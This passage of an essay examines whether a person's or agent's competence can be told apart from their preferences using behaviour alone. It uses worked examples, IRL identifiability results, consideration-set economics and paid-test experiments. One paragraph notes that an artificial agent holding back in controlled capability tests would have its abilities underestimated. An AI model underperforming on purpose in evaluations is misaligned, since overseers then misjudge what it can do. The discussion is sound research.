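Suppose the library involves a single decision. Ana stands in the lobby and chooses between the lift and the stairs. Either would certainly get her to the reading room, and she takes the lift. For the goal of arriving by the stairs, R_g is 1 for the stairs and 0 for the lift. The three degenerate pairs then give these competences:

| Compatible pair | What the planner does with R_g | Competence at using the stairs | Competence at using the lift |
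|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, reward 0 everywhere | Takes the lift, as it would for any reward | 0 | 1 |
| Greedy planner, reward 1 for the lift | Picks the highest score, so takes the stairs | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy planner, reward −1 for the lift | Picks the lowest score, so takes the lift | 0 | 0 |

All three accounts predict that Ana takes the lift. But an assistant preparing for a fire would send someone to carry her down if it relied on the indifferent or the anti-greedy account, and would leave her to walk if it relied on the greedy one. Oddly, the last column shows that on the anti-greedy account Ana would fail to take the lift if she wanted to, although she takes it every day.

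The greedy pair gives a less clear answer when the staircase has forty steps and only the top one earns a reward. The greedy planner considers only the immediate reward, which is zero for every action at the bottom, so it has to break a tie. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses ties as a general difficulty with treating planners as functions, because a function gives one policy per reward and an agent may consider several equally good. One response is to assume that the agent always breaks ties by the same rule, even if the observer doesn't know the rule. Whether the rule affects competence depends on the planner. If a planner maximizes the chance of reaching g, the tied policies all reach g equally often, so the rule makes no difference. With the greedy planner, the rule can determine whether competence is 0 or 1.

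Armstrong and Mindermann's results on simplicity also carry over. All three degenerate pairs have programs within the margin c of the shortest possible length, and within that margin, preferring shorter programs cannot distinguish a competence of 0 at using the stairs from a competence of 1.

The sign-reversed pair causes similar trouble. Suppose p and R are the sensible account of Ana. The reversed planner, given R_g, does what p would do with −R_g, which is the reward of someone who cares only about *avoiding* g. Competence under the reversed pair is therefore

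C′(g) = Pr(g | p(−R_g)).

If Ana simply prefers the lift, her competence at climbing the stairs is 0.9 under the sensible account. Under the reversed account it is 0, because she would avoid the stairs if she wanted to avoid them. Reversal can also raise competence. John's lift has its two buttons wired the wrong way round, so his competence at reaching the first floor is 0. If he wanted only to avoid that floor, he would press "B" and arrive there, so he is perfectly competent under the reversed account. In both cases the two accounts differ in program length by at most c.

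Competences between the extremes can take more code to specify. To give Ana a competence of exactly 0.37, a planner may need a special entry that specifies both the goal and a policy that achieves it with that probability, and the extra code lowers the planner's weight under a simplicity prior. An arbitrary reward needs extra code in the original setting for the same reason. A simplicity prior leaves fewer plausible candidates in both cases, but "fully competent" and "not competent at all" both remain plausible as long as c is small.

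### Knowing one half of the pair

Suppose the observer learns Ana's reward. If it is R_g, then p(R_g) = π, and her competence at g equals her performance at g. For example, if Ana cared only about climbing and still took the lift every day, her competence at climbing would be 0. The observer would still know nothing about her competence at any other goal.

Inferring competence is even harder because most people want several things at once. If Ana's reward is 1 for the stairs and 0.5 for the lift, it is not the pure reward for either goal, so strictly speaking the observer learns nothing about her competence from it. Even R_g at half strength is a different input, which an arbitrary planner may handle differently. Ruling this out requires an assumption about the planner, such as the natural one that someone who cares half as much about a goal pursues it in the same way.

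An observer who learns the whole planner can infer much more. They can give it R_g for every goal and read off all of Ana's competences without finding out what she wants. They can narrow her reward only to those that the planner turns into π. In the one-step library, if the planner is greedy, the rewards that remain possible are those that score the lift above the stairs, which is half of all possible rewards. If it is anti-greedy, the other half remain. If it is indifferent, all of them remain, so the observer learns nothing about what Ana wants despite knowing all her competences.

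Some machine learning methods try to estimate an artificial agent's abilities first, then measure how willing it is to use them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes one such method. Researchers estimate the agent's abilities in controlled environments, work out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compare it with what the agent does. If the agent also holds back in the controlled environments, they will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its willingness.

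*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known, either to fit a model of how the agent plans or to learn directly how to infer rewards from behaviour. Each such task shows the planner's output for one more reward, and a task whose reward is R_g shows the agent's competence at g.

### Two worlds that look the same

More observation does not help when two possibilities predict the same observations. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a simple version of this for AI systems that draw on a person's diaries and messages. They imagine two worlds that produce the same archive, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any procedure that works only from the archive behaves the same way in both worlds. Its chances of naming the right action in the two worlds therefore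 add up to at most 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

The argument works equally well for competence. In one world Ana has the greedy planner and would take the stairs if she wanted to. In the other she has the indifferent planner and would take the lift whatever she wanted. Suppose an estimator outputs "she is able to use the stairs" with probability q. It receives the same policy in both worlds, so q is the same in both. Its probability of error is 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, and one of these must be at least a half. The same bound holds for an estimator that outputs a number x between 0 and 1, because its error is 1 − x in the first world and x in the second.

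*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* makes the same point about rewards. When two rewards lead to the same policy, the recorded data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can use the data to tell which reward is the true one. Similarly, the policy is equally likely in both of Ana's worlds, so observing it does not change the observer's odds. Someone who began at nine to one that she could manage the stairs would still be at nine to one after learning everything she would ever do. Those odds may be good, but they are based on something other than her behavior.

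Alpay and Alpay list three things that could distinguish the worlds: reliable declarations of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. An observer who knows Ana's whole policy already knows how she would answer and what she would do if the lift were locked. The only remaining option is to restrict which worlds are possible, for example by assuming that her answers are reliable.

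The counterpart theorem has a close published parallel about opinions. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) models people who go along with a group. Their conduct does not show whether they have no judgement of their own, have one but keep quiet to protect their reputation, or are withholding it for private reasons.

The difficulty remains even for an analyst who knows how many people hold an independent judgement and how many act on it. If a hundred hold one and sixty act on it, the other forty may all fear for their reputations, all have private reasons, or be any mix of the two. To find the mix, the analyst would need to know how many would act if there were no stigma, and conduct under a single set of social conditions does not reveal that. In the comparison with capability, having no judgement is like inability and keeping quiet is like unwillingness. The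 number who would act without stigma is like competence, because it describes what people would do in circumstances that do not hold.

### Are arbitrary planners too strange to matter?

The planner in step 2 of the proof is implausible because it has a special entry for one particular want. If such planners are allowed, Ana could have a competence of 0.9 at climbing the stairs within ten minutes and 0 at climbing them within eleven. People's abilities are not this independent. Ana uses the same legs, habits and beliefs about the building for all her goals, so what she does for one goal ought to be evidence about the others.

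This is a good objection to the claim that *any* competence up to the best attainable chance fits her behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that her competence is unidentifiable, which needs only two planners that agree about π and disagree about R_g. Both planners can be quite ordinary, as in the example of Ana's terror of stairs, where her competence is 0.9 if the terror belongs to her reward and 0 if it belongs to her planner. How far realism narrows the range of possible competences depends on which family of planners the observer considers.

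Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, show how much a restriction can achieve. They describe an artificial agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent may not understand that hidden things still exist, may forget where the reward went, or may be unable to find its way round, and one failure is not enough to tell which. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, the problem is probably its understanding of hidden objects. This inference depends on what they call linking functions, formulas for how abilities and the demands of a task combine to produce success. Linking functions tie behaviour on one task to behaviour on another, which the definition of a planner does not do.

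The method was applied to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search a simulated arena for rewards, using results from 69 tasks. Leaving noise aside, its formula for the success rate multiplies a navigation term, which falls as the reward gets further away, by a vision term, which falls as the reward gets smaller. A success rate of 0.45 could come from 0.9 for navigation and 0.5 for vision, or the other way round. Moving the reward closer distinguishes the two cases, because it can raise the success rate to at most 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

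Besides the two abilities, the formula has terms for a left or right preference and for random noise, but none for not wanting the reward. It would rate an entrant that ignored the reward as short-sighted, clumsy or erratic. That risk is reasonable with programs built to win a competition. If the formula were applied to Ana, it would count every trip in the lift as a failed attempt at the stairs.

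### Is the missing assumption normative or empirical?

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions their theorem requires normative, but the word may not suit an assumption about competence. To say that Ana's competence at climbing is 0.9 is to predict that, if climbing were all she cared about, she would be upstairs within ten minutes on nine days out of ten. Somebody could check that prediction with a stopwatch, and it involves no judgment about what she ought to do or what would be good for her.

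Rewards are harder to check. Ideally, researchers would test a method for inferring them by collecting data on people's behaviour and true rewards, then seeing whether the method recovers the rewards from the behaviour. But as *Human irrationality* (2021) points out, researchers would have to infer those "true" rewards too, and if they were wrong about people's biases, the test would not expose the mistake. The study therefore used simulated people, whose rewards were known.

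This difference matters in practice. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, proposes extracting the assumptions that people share about one another's preferences, so that machines can use them. It is hard to say what could overrule a judgement about rewards that everybody shares. Shared judgements about competence are easier to overrule, because a person may do what everybody thought she couldn't. Ana's friends may all agree that she could never manage the stairs, but they are wrong if she smells smoke one afternoon and runs down them.

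However, the stopwatch measures competence only if Ana wanted to climb while it was running. If she stays in the lobby during a test, she may be unable to climb, or she may not care about the test. A bet has the same weakness, because the observer knows how much money is at stake but not how much she wants it. For the tasks with known rewards in *Supervised Reward Inference*, someone likewise has to assume that the person has adopted the task's reward as their own. Armstrong and Mindermann accept a version of this point. They say that in practice we could tell whether Alice the poker player wanted Bob or his money by watching her play when she knew his cards, but that anyone who reads people in this way is "already making huge amounts of normative assumptions". Ana's policy already includes her behaviour in every such test, so if the tests could settle her competence without further assumptions,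 the counterpart theorem would be false.

A realist about rewards would reject the contrast for a different reason. If wanting something is a state of the brain, then "Ana wants to climb" is as much a fact as "Ana would get to the top". Someone who sees only her behaviour cannot tell whether either is true, but a neuroscientist might find out. On this view neither assumption is normative, and the two theorems show only that behaviour is incomplete evidence.

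Steven Byrnes pointed out in an online exchange with Armstrong that even a perfect model of Ana's brain would come without labels showing which parts are her wants. This is also a problem for inferring her competence. To find out what Ana would do if she cared only about climbing, a researcher would have to replace her wants in the model with that one and leave everything else alone, which requires knowing which parts are her wants.

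But inferring competence takes less of this knowledge than inferring reward. The researcher must be able to read everything Ana wants to learn her reward, but only has to find one brain state, or one situation, in which climbing is all she cares about to learn her competence at climbing. If her child were crying at the top of the stairs, most people would agree that she was in such a situation, though they would still be relying on an assumption about mothers.

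The missing assumption therefore seems to have two parts. The first is a decision about whether something like Ana's terror of stairs belongs to her wants or to her way of pursuing them. That decision is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, at least until a realist can point to the boundary in the brain. The second part is what her planner would do with a new goal once someone has drawn the boundary. This is an empirical question, though it may be hard to test. The boundary may also reasonably differ with the purpose. A fire warden should count the terror as part of Ana's planner, because she will still have it when the alarm goes off. A therapist who hopes to cure her of it also needs to know how well she would climb without it.

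## What successes and physical limits can establish

By the counterpart theorem, Ana's behaviour fits any competence from 0 up to her best attainable chance. A mild assumption about her planner can raise the bottom of that range. The *monotonicity assumption* is that a person pursuing a goal does at least as well at it as when pursuing anything else. In symbols, for every reward R′,

Pr(g | p(R_g)) ≥ Pr(g | p(R′)).

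The bounds, proofs and calculations about Ana below are original derivations from the definitions of Armstrong and Mindermann, not published results.

### Two bounds on competence

Ana's actual reward R is one of the rewards that R′ can stand for, so C(g) ≥ Pr(g | p(R)) = V(g). Her competence is at least her performance. It also can't exceed her best attainable chance, because no policy does. Therefore

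V(g) ≤ C(g) ≤ V*(g).

Suppose Ana now takes the stairs on some mornings and reaches the reading room that way on 2 mornings out of 10. (Armstrong and Mindermann use deterministic policies, but note that their set-up can imitate random ones.) The school party still blocks the landing one morning in ten, so anyone's success rate by the stairs is at most 0.9. Ana's competence at climbing is therefore between 0.2 and 0.9.

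Both ends of the range are possible. The constant planner returns her policy π for every reward, including R_g, so C = V, which is the lower end. The monotonicity assumption holds because she does equally well at g whatever she pursues.

A fully rational planner, which in every situation picks the action with the highest expected total reward, gives the upper end of the range. Paired with a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, it returns π, because any departure loses a point. Given R_g, it picks a policy with the best possible chance of reaching g, so C = V*, and the assumption holds because nobody could do better. A planner that works like the rational one on a random half of her mornings and like the constant one on the rest gives a value halfway between, which for Ana is 0.55. Other fractions give all the other values in the range, so the assumption can't narrow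 the range any further.

The same assumption does not constrain Ana's reward at all, because the constant planner satisfies it and fits every reward. Competence and performance are probabilities of the same event, so one can limit the other. A reward, however, is a set of scores, and her policy contains no scores to compare it with.

Monotonicity excludes the anti-greedy planner, on which wanting to take the lift would stop Ana from taking it. This doesn't help identify her reward, because the opposite of her true reward still fits her behavior when paired with the constant planner. A stronger version would require Ana to do better at climbing when she wants to climb than she would under at least one alternative want. That would also exclude the constant planner, and so the account on which an Ana who never climbs cares only about climbing. But it would add only that this Ana's competence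 is above 0, by an unspecified amount.

Even the weaker version is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because Ana's policy doesn't show what she would do if she wanted other things.

### Why failures count for less than successes

Watching Ana in forty buildings did nothing to determine her reward, but more varied observation can help with her competence. Suppose that several kinds of morning set her the same task, so that her competence at it is the same on all of them, while her reasons for climbing vary. Each kind of morning s has its own performance V_s, and each is a lower bound, so

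C ≥ max V_s.

If she gets up the stairs on 2 of 10 mornings when the lift works and on 7 of 10 when it is broken, her competence is at least 0.7. Pooling the records would hide this. At these rates, she would succeed 27 times in 110 over 100 mornings with a working lift and 10 with a broken one, a rate of about 0.25.

A new kind of morning can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. If Ana never climbs on rainy days, those days contribute a performance of 0 and don't change the maximum. Her failures don't affect the upper bound either, because it depends on the environment and the policies open to her. If an observer knows only that she has taken the lift on a thousand mornings in a row, the range is still 0 to 0.9, as it was after the first morning.

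To lower the upper bound, the observer needs to know something besides the failures. A doctor might find that her knees could not get her past the first landing, which would mean V* is 0. Or the observer might know that climbing was all she cared about on those mornings, which would make a thousand failures strong evidence that she couldn't do it, but the observer can't get that knowledge from her behaviour.

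The claim that Ana faces the same task on different mornings also needs defending. A broken lift probably doesn't change the stairs. Smoke in the building can affect her performance as well as her reasons, since fear may make her faster or clumsier, and high stakes can make people perform worse.

The upper bound is often loose, because V* counts policies that a person would have no reason to choose. With Lizzie's hundred buttons, V* is 1 although her competence is only 0.01. An observer who knows that she has no idea which button wins can lower the bound to 0.01 by averaging each policy's success over the hundred possible winning buttons. Unlike V*, this tighter bound depends on what Lizzie knows as well as on the buttons.

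### Luck

Performance is a probability, but an observer sees only how often someone succeeded. If "2 mornings of 10" describes Ana's whole policy, 0.2 is a firm lower bound on what she can do, but if it describes ten particular mornings, she may have been lucky. Someone with a true success rate of 0.037 would succeed on two or more mornings out of ten about 5% of the time, so the lower bound drops to 0.037 at the usual 95% confidence level. With 200 successes in a thousand mornings, it would be about 0.18.

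A lucky success is harder to guard against. Kenny's hopeless darts player hits the bull's-eye once in two thousand throws. A spectator who saw only that throw has seen one success in one attempt, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.05, a hundred times the player's real success rate. A 95% level allows for being wrong one time in twenty, but it assumes that the spectator picked the throw without knowing how it would end. In two thousand throws the player has a 63% chance of hitting at least once, and people will talk about the hit rather than the misses.

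Taking the highest rate over many kinds of morning has the same weakness. Suppose Ana's true rate is 0.2 on each of twenty kinds of morning, and the observer records ten mornings of each. There is almost an even chance that at least one kind will have five or more successes, and an observer who took the maximum would then put her competence at 0.5 or above. The observer can correct for this by watching new mornings of the most successful kind.

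### When trying makes things worse

Suppose Ana falls asleep within twenty minutes on eight nights out of ten when she is thinking about something else, but on only three out of ten when she is trying to sleep. Her performance when she isn't trying is 0.8 and her competence is 0.3, so the monotonicity assumption is false for this goal and the lower bound is wrong.

John's lift, whose two buttons are wired the wrong way round, is a cleaner counterexample because nothing about it is random. An observer who saw only the trips John makes when he wants the basement would see him reach the first floor every time and credit him with perfect competence at getting there, but his actual competence at reaching the first floor is 0.

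Monotonicity holds for anyone who, while pursuing a goal, could do whatever they do when pursuing something else, and would do it if they had no better plan. John could press "B", but he doesn't know that it is the button to press. Ana may know that a wandering mind brings sleep but be unable to let hers wander on purpose. Sometimes an indirect method solves her problem. If she knows that a dull book sends her to sleep, wanting to sleep will lead her to the book, and trying may no longer make sleep less likely.

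An observer can also weaken the assumption by allowing that trying may lower the person's chance of success, but by at most ε. Then C ≥ V − ε. For climbing stairs, ε is probably close to 0, and for falling asleep it would have to be 0.5 or more. The observer has to choose ε separately for each goal and can't infer it from the policy.

Ana's successes establish that V ≤ V*, and this requires no assumption about her mind. If she sometimes falls asleep within twenty minutes, doing so is possible for her, even if she can't do it by trying.

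### Options that a person never takes

The upper bound is only as accurate as the list of policies open to Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer that list, but in practice observers often have to infer it from choices. If Ana can use the stairs but prefers the lift, an observer who lists only the routes she has taken will leave out the stairs and wrongly calculate a V* of 0. Listing every route on the building plan instead might include a staircase that is locked to visitors.

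A route that Ana never takes may be unavailable, unnoticed or unwanted. Economists face the same ambiguity when they study shoppers. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *feasible set*, which contains every alternative on offer, from the *choice set*, which contains the ones a person actually chooses from. The choice set may be a fact that nobody recorded, such as which colleges admitted a student, or it may exist only in the person's head, such as which computers a buyer knew about. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats both as a single identification problem, which is reasonable for studying preferences. The difference matters for studying ability, because a student whom a college rejected needs different help from one who never heard of it.

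If a person has only one option, her choice reveals nothing about her preferences. If an analyst allows for that possibility in every choice, Theorem 1 applies again. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that unless we restrict what people are assumed to notice, any preference can explain any choices, because we can always claim that a person ignored everything except what she picked. That claim is the counterpart of the constant planner for consumer choice.

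### When removing an option changes the choice

Masatlioglu and colleagues propose the restriction that removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change which options she notices. They call a pattern of attention with this property an *attention filter*.

Suppose the library has a passenger lift, a staircase and a goods lift. With all three open, Ana takes the passenger lift. When the stairs are closed, she takes the goods lift. If she had not noticed the stairs, closing them would not have changed what she noticed, and she would have taken the passenger lift again. She must therefore have noticed the stairs when they were open, and since she still took the passenger lift, she prefers it to the stairs.

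The inference goes no further than that. Suppose she also picks the passenger lift over the stairs when only those two are open, and the stairs over the goods lift when the passenger lift is shut. She may like the goods lift best and overlook it whenever the stairs are open. Or she may like it least and take it only because she somehow overlooks the passenger lift when the stairs are closed. Both accounts fit everything she does. Masatlioglu and colleagues infer a preference only if it holds in every account that fits the choices. Here, the only such preference is for the passenger lift over the stairs.

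Their method can show that a customer prefers one product to another even when her purchases seem to suggest the opposite. In one of their examples, a supermarket has two aisles and a customer only ever visits the first. The shop never puts products x and y in the same aisle, and it puts y in the first aisle whenever y is in stock. She therefore never buys x while y is available, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she prefers y. With everything in stock, she buys z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and she buys x. When z sells out too, t moves into the first aisle and she buys t. The first change in what she buys shows that she prefers z to y, and the second shows that she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y.

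The attention filter suits a person who doesn't know what she is missing, or who looks only at the first page of search results. It suits a crowded shelf less well, because removing an unnoticed packet might make the one behind it easier to see. The method can separate "unnoticed" from "unwanted", but only if the observer already knows the feasible set, meaning the options that were available.

The method in *Revealed Attention* gives no information about the Ana who always takes the lift, because closing the stairs doesn't change her choice. As the paper acknowledges in a footnote, a person whose choices are perfectly consistent may be aware of every option or only of the one she takes. To learn something in such cases, *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) adds the assumption that a person notices at least two options, on the grounds that a choice without any comparison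 is hardly a choice. In a library with one lift and one staircase, this implies that Ana has noticed both and prefers the lift, but only because the assumption rules out the possibility that she thinks the stairs are closed.

With more options, the assumption is less drastic and less informative. Barseghyan and colleagues show that if a person chooses from at least κ of the D feasible options, the one she picks must be among her D − κ + 1 favourites. With five options and κ = 2, this rules out only that she picked the one she likes least. They applied the idea to households' choices of car insurance deductibles and found that their model can explain those choices only if more than three in four households chose from a limited set. The households may not have considered some deductibles, or may not have been quoted them.

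A good fit doesn't show that inattention was the cause, either. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice can be rewritten as special cases of the limited-attention model.

### Attention as a matter of chance

Choices that vary from day to day carry more information. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) suppose that a person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), and then takes the best of those she has noticed. If she notices none, she falls back on a default, such as leaving the shop. The probability that she chooses a from a menu A is

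p(a, A) = γ(a) × ∏ (1 − γ(b)),

where the product runs over the options b in A that she prefers to a. She takes a if she notices it and misses everything better.

Suppose Ana takes the stairs on 50% of mornings and the lift on 45%, and goes home on the other 5%. She may prefer the stairs, noticing them with probability 0.5 and the lift with probability 0.9, so that she takes the lift on 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of mornings. Or she may prefer the lift, noticing it with probability 0.45 and the stairs with probability 0.91. Closing one route at a time would show which explanation is right, because removing an option changes only how often she chooses the options she ranks below it. If she prefers the stairs, closing them raises her use of the lift to 90%, while closing the lift leaves her use of the stairs at 50%. If she prefers the lift, closing the stairs leaves her use of the lift at 45%.

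With a third route, an observer can calculate the attention probabilities without knowing her preferences, just from how often she goes home. Write h(a, b) for the probability that she goes home when only routes a and b are open. Then

γ(a) = 1 − √[h(a, b) h(a, c) / h(b, c)].

If she notices the goods lift with probability 0.2, she goes home on 5% of mornings when only the stairs and the passenger lift are open, 40% when only the stairs and the goods lift are open, and 8% when only the two lifts are open. From these rates, the probability that she notices the stairs is 1 − √(0.05 × 0.4 / 0.08) = 0.5, which is the correct value.

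These results require a default option, choices from many different menus, and attention to each option that doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. The last requirement matters most, because Manzini and Mariotti prove that if attention γ(a) may vary freely from menu to menu, every preference fits every pattern of choice. They defend fixed attention by citing evidence that people's chances of considering different brands are at most weakly correlated. The observer must also know which menu each choice was made from. Azrieli and Rehbeck prove that if the records show only how often each route was open and how often Ana took each one, the standard model in which she maximises a randomly varying preference fits any such records.

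Even when the data determine the value of γ, they don't determine what γ is the probability of. Manzini and Mariotti observe that their formula also describes someone who notices everything but is "in the mood" for option a only with probability γ(a). The two people make identical choices. But if a waiter mistakenly brought a dish they rank higher than the one they ordered, a diner who had overlooked it on the menu would be pleased, while one who wasn't in the mood for it would be annoyed. Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, generalise the same rule and interpret it as random availability.

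These interpretations imply very different things about what Ana can do. Suppose that she prefers the stairs, that they are not among her options on half of all mornings, and that anyone who starts climbing them arrives.

| Why the stairs drop out | Best attainable chance | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has locked them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ana doesn't notice them | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ana isn't in the mood for them | 1 | 1 |

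Her performance is 0.5 in every row. The competence in the middle row is correct only if γ is fixed, meaning that she would notice the stairs no more often if climbing were all she cared about. If she would look harder for them, her competence is higher.

### Unequal responses to price

Shops and insurers often change prices but seldom remove products to test the effect. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses these price changes to study inattention. In standard models where buyers consider every option, responses to price are symmetric, so a one-dollar rise in the price of plan A moves as many people to plan B as a one-dollar rise in the price of B moves to A. The responses can be asymmetric when buyers overlook some options.

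Consider people who stay in last year's insurance plan unless its price p₀ makes them look around, which happens with probability μ(p₀). Let s₀ be the share who stay and s_j the share who choose a rival plan j. A rise in p₀ drives some people away because the plan is now worse value, and also makes more people look. A rise in the rival's price p_j has only the first kind of effect. Subtracting one response from the other cancels the part they have in common and leaves

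∂s_j/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p_j = s_j × ∂(ln μ)/∂p₀.

Suppose the rival has 20% of customers. Suppose also that a one-dollar rise in p₀ moves 3% of all customers to it, and a one-dollar rise in its own price moves 1% back. Dividing the difference, 0.02, by the rival's share, 0.2, gives 0.1, so an extra dollar on last year's plan makes people about 10% more likely to look. This calculation gives only the change in attention. To find the level, one has to assume that everybody looks once the price is high enough, or that μ follows a particular formula.

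Abaluck and Adams-Prassl list the other assumptions. People who look must respond to price the same way for every plan. The price of at least one plan must not affect whether people look at the others. Whatever else affects attention must be unrelated to whatever else affects preference. This last assumption would fail if, for example, people who dislike paperwork both avoid looking and prefer simple plans.

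They tested a related version of the method, in which each product has its own chance of being considered, on 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices from random subsets of ten bookshop items, with more expensive items appearing more often. A conventional model that assumed all ten items were always on offer estimated the effect of price at −0.05, compared with −0.17 when the estimate used the items actually shown. The conventional estimate was too weak because the model attributed the effect of frequent appearance to popularity. The new method, using only the choices and prices, gave −0.16 or −0.20 depending on how they estimated it, and it recovered fairly accurately how price affected an item's chance of appearing.

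That is impressive as a test of separating preference from everything else. But a student couldn't have bought the items missing from her screen, so she hadn't overlooked them. The method estimated how often each item was *unavailable*, and if nobody had known about the screens, the same numbers would have been reported as inattention. The paper acknowledges this breadth and lists hidden constraints on people's choices as one possible cause of limited consideration.

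For many purposes, it is enough to separate preference from the other causes of behaviour. More than 90% of people in Medicare Part D, the American prescription-drug insurance programme, keep their plan from year to year. If they stay because changing plans is a burden, moving them automatically to a cheaper plan just makes them opt out or bear that burden. If they stay because they never look at other plans, moving them may help. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring a large benefit.

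Experimenters can infer more by controlling one of the causes. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment that varied how hard it was to consider the options. What people considered changed with the difficulty, while the data were consistent with stable preferences. Researchers can also follow the same people for longer. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) recovers both choice sets and preferences from repeated choices, if only a few choice sets are possible or the record is long enough. It uses data on household purchases of breakfast cereal.

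### Asking people what they can do

Some researchers ask people directly instead of inferring from what they do. Market researchers ask buyers which products they considered, and health researchers ask people what they are able to do. Respondents to the ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that health economists developed from Sen's idea of capability, choose from statements ranging from "I am able to be completely independent" to being unable to be independent at all. The SF-36, a widely used health survey, includes a question about whether a person's health limits them in climbing one flight of stairs.

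Questions like these can separate people whose behaviour is the same, such as Sen's fasting and starving people, if we assume that respondents are honest and know their own abilities. Dishonesty is a problem mainly when respondents stand to gain or lose from their answers. Someone claiming disability benefits has a reason to understate what she can do, and a pilot at a medical examination has a reason to overstate it.

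People may not know what they can do, even when they have nothing at stake in the answer. If Ana hasn't climbed a staircase for months, she can only predict whether she could, and she may have a phobia that she will discover only on the first step. If she wrongly believes the library stairs are closed, her answer also depends on the wording. She will honestly say no if asked whether she can get to the third floor on foot, but if the form only asks about limits due to health, she will honestly report none, and her reason for taking the lift will go unrecorded.

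People can't report on options they have never noticed, and naming an option in a question may change the answer. If we ask Ana whether she could use the staircase behind the cloakroom, she learns from the question that the staircase exists. Respondents may also hold different things fixed when they say "can". For example, one person may say she is unable to do something because she promised not to, while another counts only physical limits such as bad knees.

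Behaviour can contradict these answers only when they deny an ability. If Ana says she can't climb the stairs and someone then sees her climb them, her answer was wrong, at least about what is possible for her. If she says she can climb them but always takes the lift, her behaviour doesn't contradict her.

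## Changing the incentive to tell cannot from will not

Ana's friend could stop asking questions and offer her a hundred euros to walk up to the third floor. If she walks up, she was able to. If she turns the money down and takes the lift, the friend will start to suspect that she can't manage the stairs. Written out, the argument behind that suspicion is:

1. The incentive is strong enough that the person pursues the goal.
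2. The incentive does not itself change what she is able to do.
3. She still fails.
4. Therefore she is unable to reach the goal.

Let R′ be Ana's reward once the money is on offer, and V′ = Pr(g | p(R′)) her performance under the offer. If she now pursues g as she would if it were all she cared about, and the offer leaves her competence alone, then V′ = C(g). A V′ close to 0 therefore means a competence close to 0. (This formal version, the model of effort and the calculations about Ana below are original derivations, not published results.)

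"Unable" in the last step only means low competence, so it also covers the case where Ana's knees are fine but she believes the stairs are closed.

The premises can't be inferred from Ana's policy, so they need other evidence. Much of that evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to do well on tests.

### Paying students just before a test

Students who report trying harder on a test tend to score higher, but this doesn't show that effort raises scores. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) point out that a student may stop trying because she can't answer the questions. So they chose at random which students to pay.

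The test consisted of 25 mathematics questions from past rounds of PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. A student's PISA score has no consequences for her. In 2012, the United States ranked 36th of 65 countries and economies in mathematics, and Shanghai ranked first.

In 2016 the researchers gave the test to 447 tenth-grade students at two American high schools and 280 at three schools in Shanghai. One American school was a high-performing private boarding school, and the other was a large public school with low and average performers. The unpaid group just took the test. American students in the paid group each received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and were told that the money was theirs, but that they would lose a dollar for every wrong or missing answer. Students in Shanghai received 90 renminbi on the same terms, an amount the researchers chose by comparing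 Big Mac prices in the two countries.

The students knew beforehand only that they would take part in an experiment on decision-making. They heard about the money immediately before the test, so nobody could study for it. The money could therefore affect only what students did during those 25 minutes, which supports the premise that the incentive does not change ability.

Unpaid American students answered about 10 questions correctly on average. Those who were paid answered 1.36 to 1.59 more, a gain of 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations, depending on which student characteristics the analysis controlled for. In Shanghai the gain was 0.22 to 0.25 of a question, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

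Much of the American gain came late in the test. Unpaid Americans left many questions blank in the second half, and paying them raised the share they attempted there by about 10 percentage points. It also raised the share of attempted questions that they got right by about 4 percentage points, whereas guessing alone would probably have lowered it. Some groups gained a lot. According to a column on VoxEU, regular-track students at the second school went from 13.3 correct answers to 17. The unpaid scores therefore understated what these students could do.

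The weakest students are the closest parallel to the argument about Ana. Americans whose earlier results predicted a score below about 11 attempted more questions when paid, much as the others did, but their scores hardly rose. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that these students may not have understood the material. The extra attempts are some evidence that they wanted the money, so unwillingness is a less likely explanation. They are weaker evidence of hard work, since students lost nothing by guessing. The group's estimated gain was 0.76 of a question with a standard error of 0.61, which is compatible with no gain or with a gain of nearly two questions.

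The Shanghai result looked fragile at first because the researchers had assigned only eight classes, each as a whole, to one group or the other. According to the trial's registry entry, Gneezy (2018), they repeated the experiment in Shanghai in 2018, assigning students individually and adding a fourth school, which brought the sample there to 656. In the 2016 data, paid boys in Shanghai had seemed to gain 1.13 questions, but in the full sample that gain shrank to 0.07. The published version, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), again reports a substantial improvement among the Americans and none in Shanghai. The researchers registered the trial in December 2018, months after they had finished collecting data, so the registration did not restrict their choice of analysis.

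### From 36th place to 19th

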